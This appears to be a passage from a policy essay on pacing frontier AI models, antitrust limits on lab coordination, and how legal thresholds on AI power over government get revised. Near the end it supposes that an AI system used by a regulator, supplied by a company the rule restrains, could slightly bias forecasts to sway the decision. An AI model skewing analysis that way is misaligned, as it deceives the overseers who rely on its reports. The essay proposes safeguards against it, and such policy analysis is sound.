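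Amodei has also changed his mind about how to pace the most advanced models. In September he considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he now prefers to have a qualified agency block models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, since this rewards developers for making models safer. The agency could stop an internal training run as well as a release. Parekh calls this close to "a license to train". It would give officials great power over developers, so Amodei asks for a defined administrative process.

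OpenAI published its proposal to limit superintelligence on the same day. The company presents the limit as a way to keep people in control of the future, which relates more closely to political power than Amodei's list of risks does. But Parekh notes that OpenAI specifies no role for government and no means of enforcement, so for now each company would apply the limit to itself.

Outside checks can also be weaker than they sound. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that risk reports and tests would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. He also reports that the laboratories have not given their embedded evaluators the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

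Pacing solves only part of the problem of AI power over government. It would help keep a compute or capability threshold meaningful for longer. If a threshold goes out of date after capability has grown tenfold, halving the rate of growth would make it last twice as long. But pacing would do nothing about dependence on existing models. A ministry could dismiss its caseworkers and give all their work to a model from 2026 even if AI development had stopped worldwide.

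### The antitrust obstacle

American companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow AI development. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever good they do. A joint promise to develop AI more slowly could look like one of these. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms.

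Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. The law firm Holland & Knight suggests that an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend. An existing law on cooperative research offers partial protection.

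Several writers had raised the problem before Amodei's essays. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that cooperation between laboratories could prevent a race to the bottom, but that companies fear scrutiny from competition authorities in America and abroad. In June, Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested. In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination was "legally challenging".

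The proposals from November largely avoid this obstacle. Anthropic can wait 14 days with its own model without anyone's agreement. A law that makes every company wait is not an agreement between competitors either, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law. The objection that pacing would create a cartel is partly economic, so it still applies even if the slowdown is lawful. A statute at least requires elected legislators to vote for the slowdown and lets them end it.

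Amodei also argues, as Lotz reports, that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. Developers might face several definitions at once, but if Congress set a threshold and then neglected it, California or New York could still tighten their own.

### Speed, lobbying and direction

The table compares the methods for updating a limit. The last column shows which way the changes have gone.

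| Method and example | How fast it can change | Where lobbyists can press | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power: EU compute threshold | Months | Commission, then Parliament and governments | None |
| Executive power: US computer exports, 1996–2002 | Months | White House and Congress | Looser every time |
| Annual review: SB 53 | A year or more | State department, then legislature | First report due by January 2027 |
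| Fixed figure: Dodd-Frank | Took eight years | Congress | Looser |
| Share cap: US television | Number needs no routine update | Congress and the counting rules | Looser, then tighter, then looser |
| Relative score: global banks | Automatic, every year | Choice of measures | Both ways |
| Clause for unknown technology: ABM Treaty | Applies at once | Whoever interprets it | Looser in 1985, stricter again by 1993 |
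| Expiry date: Patriot Act | On the set date | Legislature | Most powers made permanent, others lapsed |
| Duty that waits for a tool | As tools improve | Whoever certifies the tools | Untried |

Limits that can be changed quickly have often been loosened. The president raised the computer threshold five times in under three years, and the television regulator reversed itself within eight months. Nobody has yet used the power to change the EU's figure. A slow procedure makes any threshold harder to change, including a bad one.

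A legislature could set one procedure for tightening a limit and another for loosening it. An agency could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse within a year unless the legislature confirmed it. Only the legislature could loosen a limit, and only after an independent auditor had published a report. Under this arrangement, officials could have covered Nvidia's A800 as soon as they were able to describe it, while each increase in the computer threshold would have needed a vote. Companies would complain that an agency's mistake could burden them for a year, so the agency's power to act alone should be confined to measures that are easy to undo, such as extra reporting.

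An agency that revises limits on power over government may be part of the government those limits are supposed to restrain. A minister who wants to automate casework faster has a reason to raise the cap, and so does his supplier, so neither is likely to oppose an increase. The television cap had companies on both sides, since local stations that feared the big networks campaigned to keep it low. An audit office that answers to parliament would be better placed to revise such a limit, as it would be to judge dependence.

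### How far the comparisons carry

These cases are well known mostly because something went wrong, so limits probably fail less often than the cases suggest. The cases also differ from AI in ways that matter for particular methods.

Of the earlier limits, the computer export controls dealt with the technology whose pace of change was closest to AI's. Any threshold that follows the market could lose its meaning as theirs did. But those controls were meant to keep a product out of other countries, where the American government had no authority. A government that limits how its own ministries use AI can enforce the limit through budgets and contracts, even if anyone can download the model for free.

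Bank scores and audience shares depend on figures that regulators have collected for decades. No government has comparable figures for the share of its decisions that each AI supplier handles. Governments could copy the formulas quickly, but setting up the counts would take years, and a ministry that started today would still know its own caseload far better than any outsider. Share caps are therefore well suited to benefits or tax cases, which agencies already number, but poorly suited to advice given to ministers.

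The two parties to the ABM Treaty watched each other constantly, and each could threaten to build weapons if the other cheated. A ministry and its AI supplier, by contrast, usually want the same thing, and the citizens who might object can't see the system at work. Enforcing a broad clause about future technology would therefore require someone with standing to sue and access to the records.

Unlike banks and broadcasters, AI systems can also do the regulator's own analysis. An agency revising an AI threshold may well use an AI system to draft the analysis, forecast the effects and summarise public comments, and the system may come from a company the threshold restrains. A slight bias in the forecasts could influence the agency's decision more than a lobbyist's visit. The agency could guard against this by running the same analysis on systems from two rival suppliers, and by having its own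 staff read a random sample of the comments before they see either summary.
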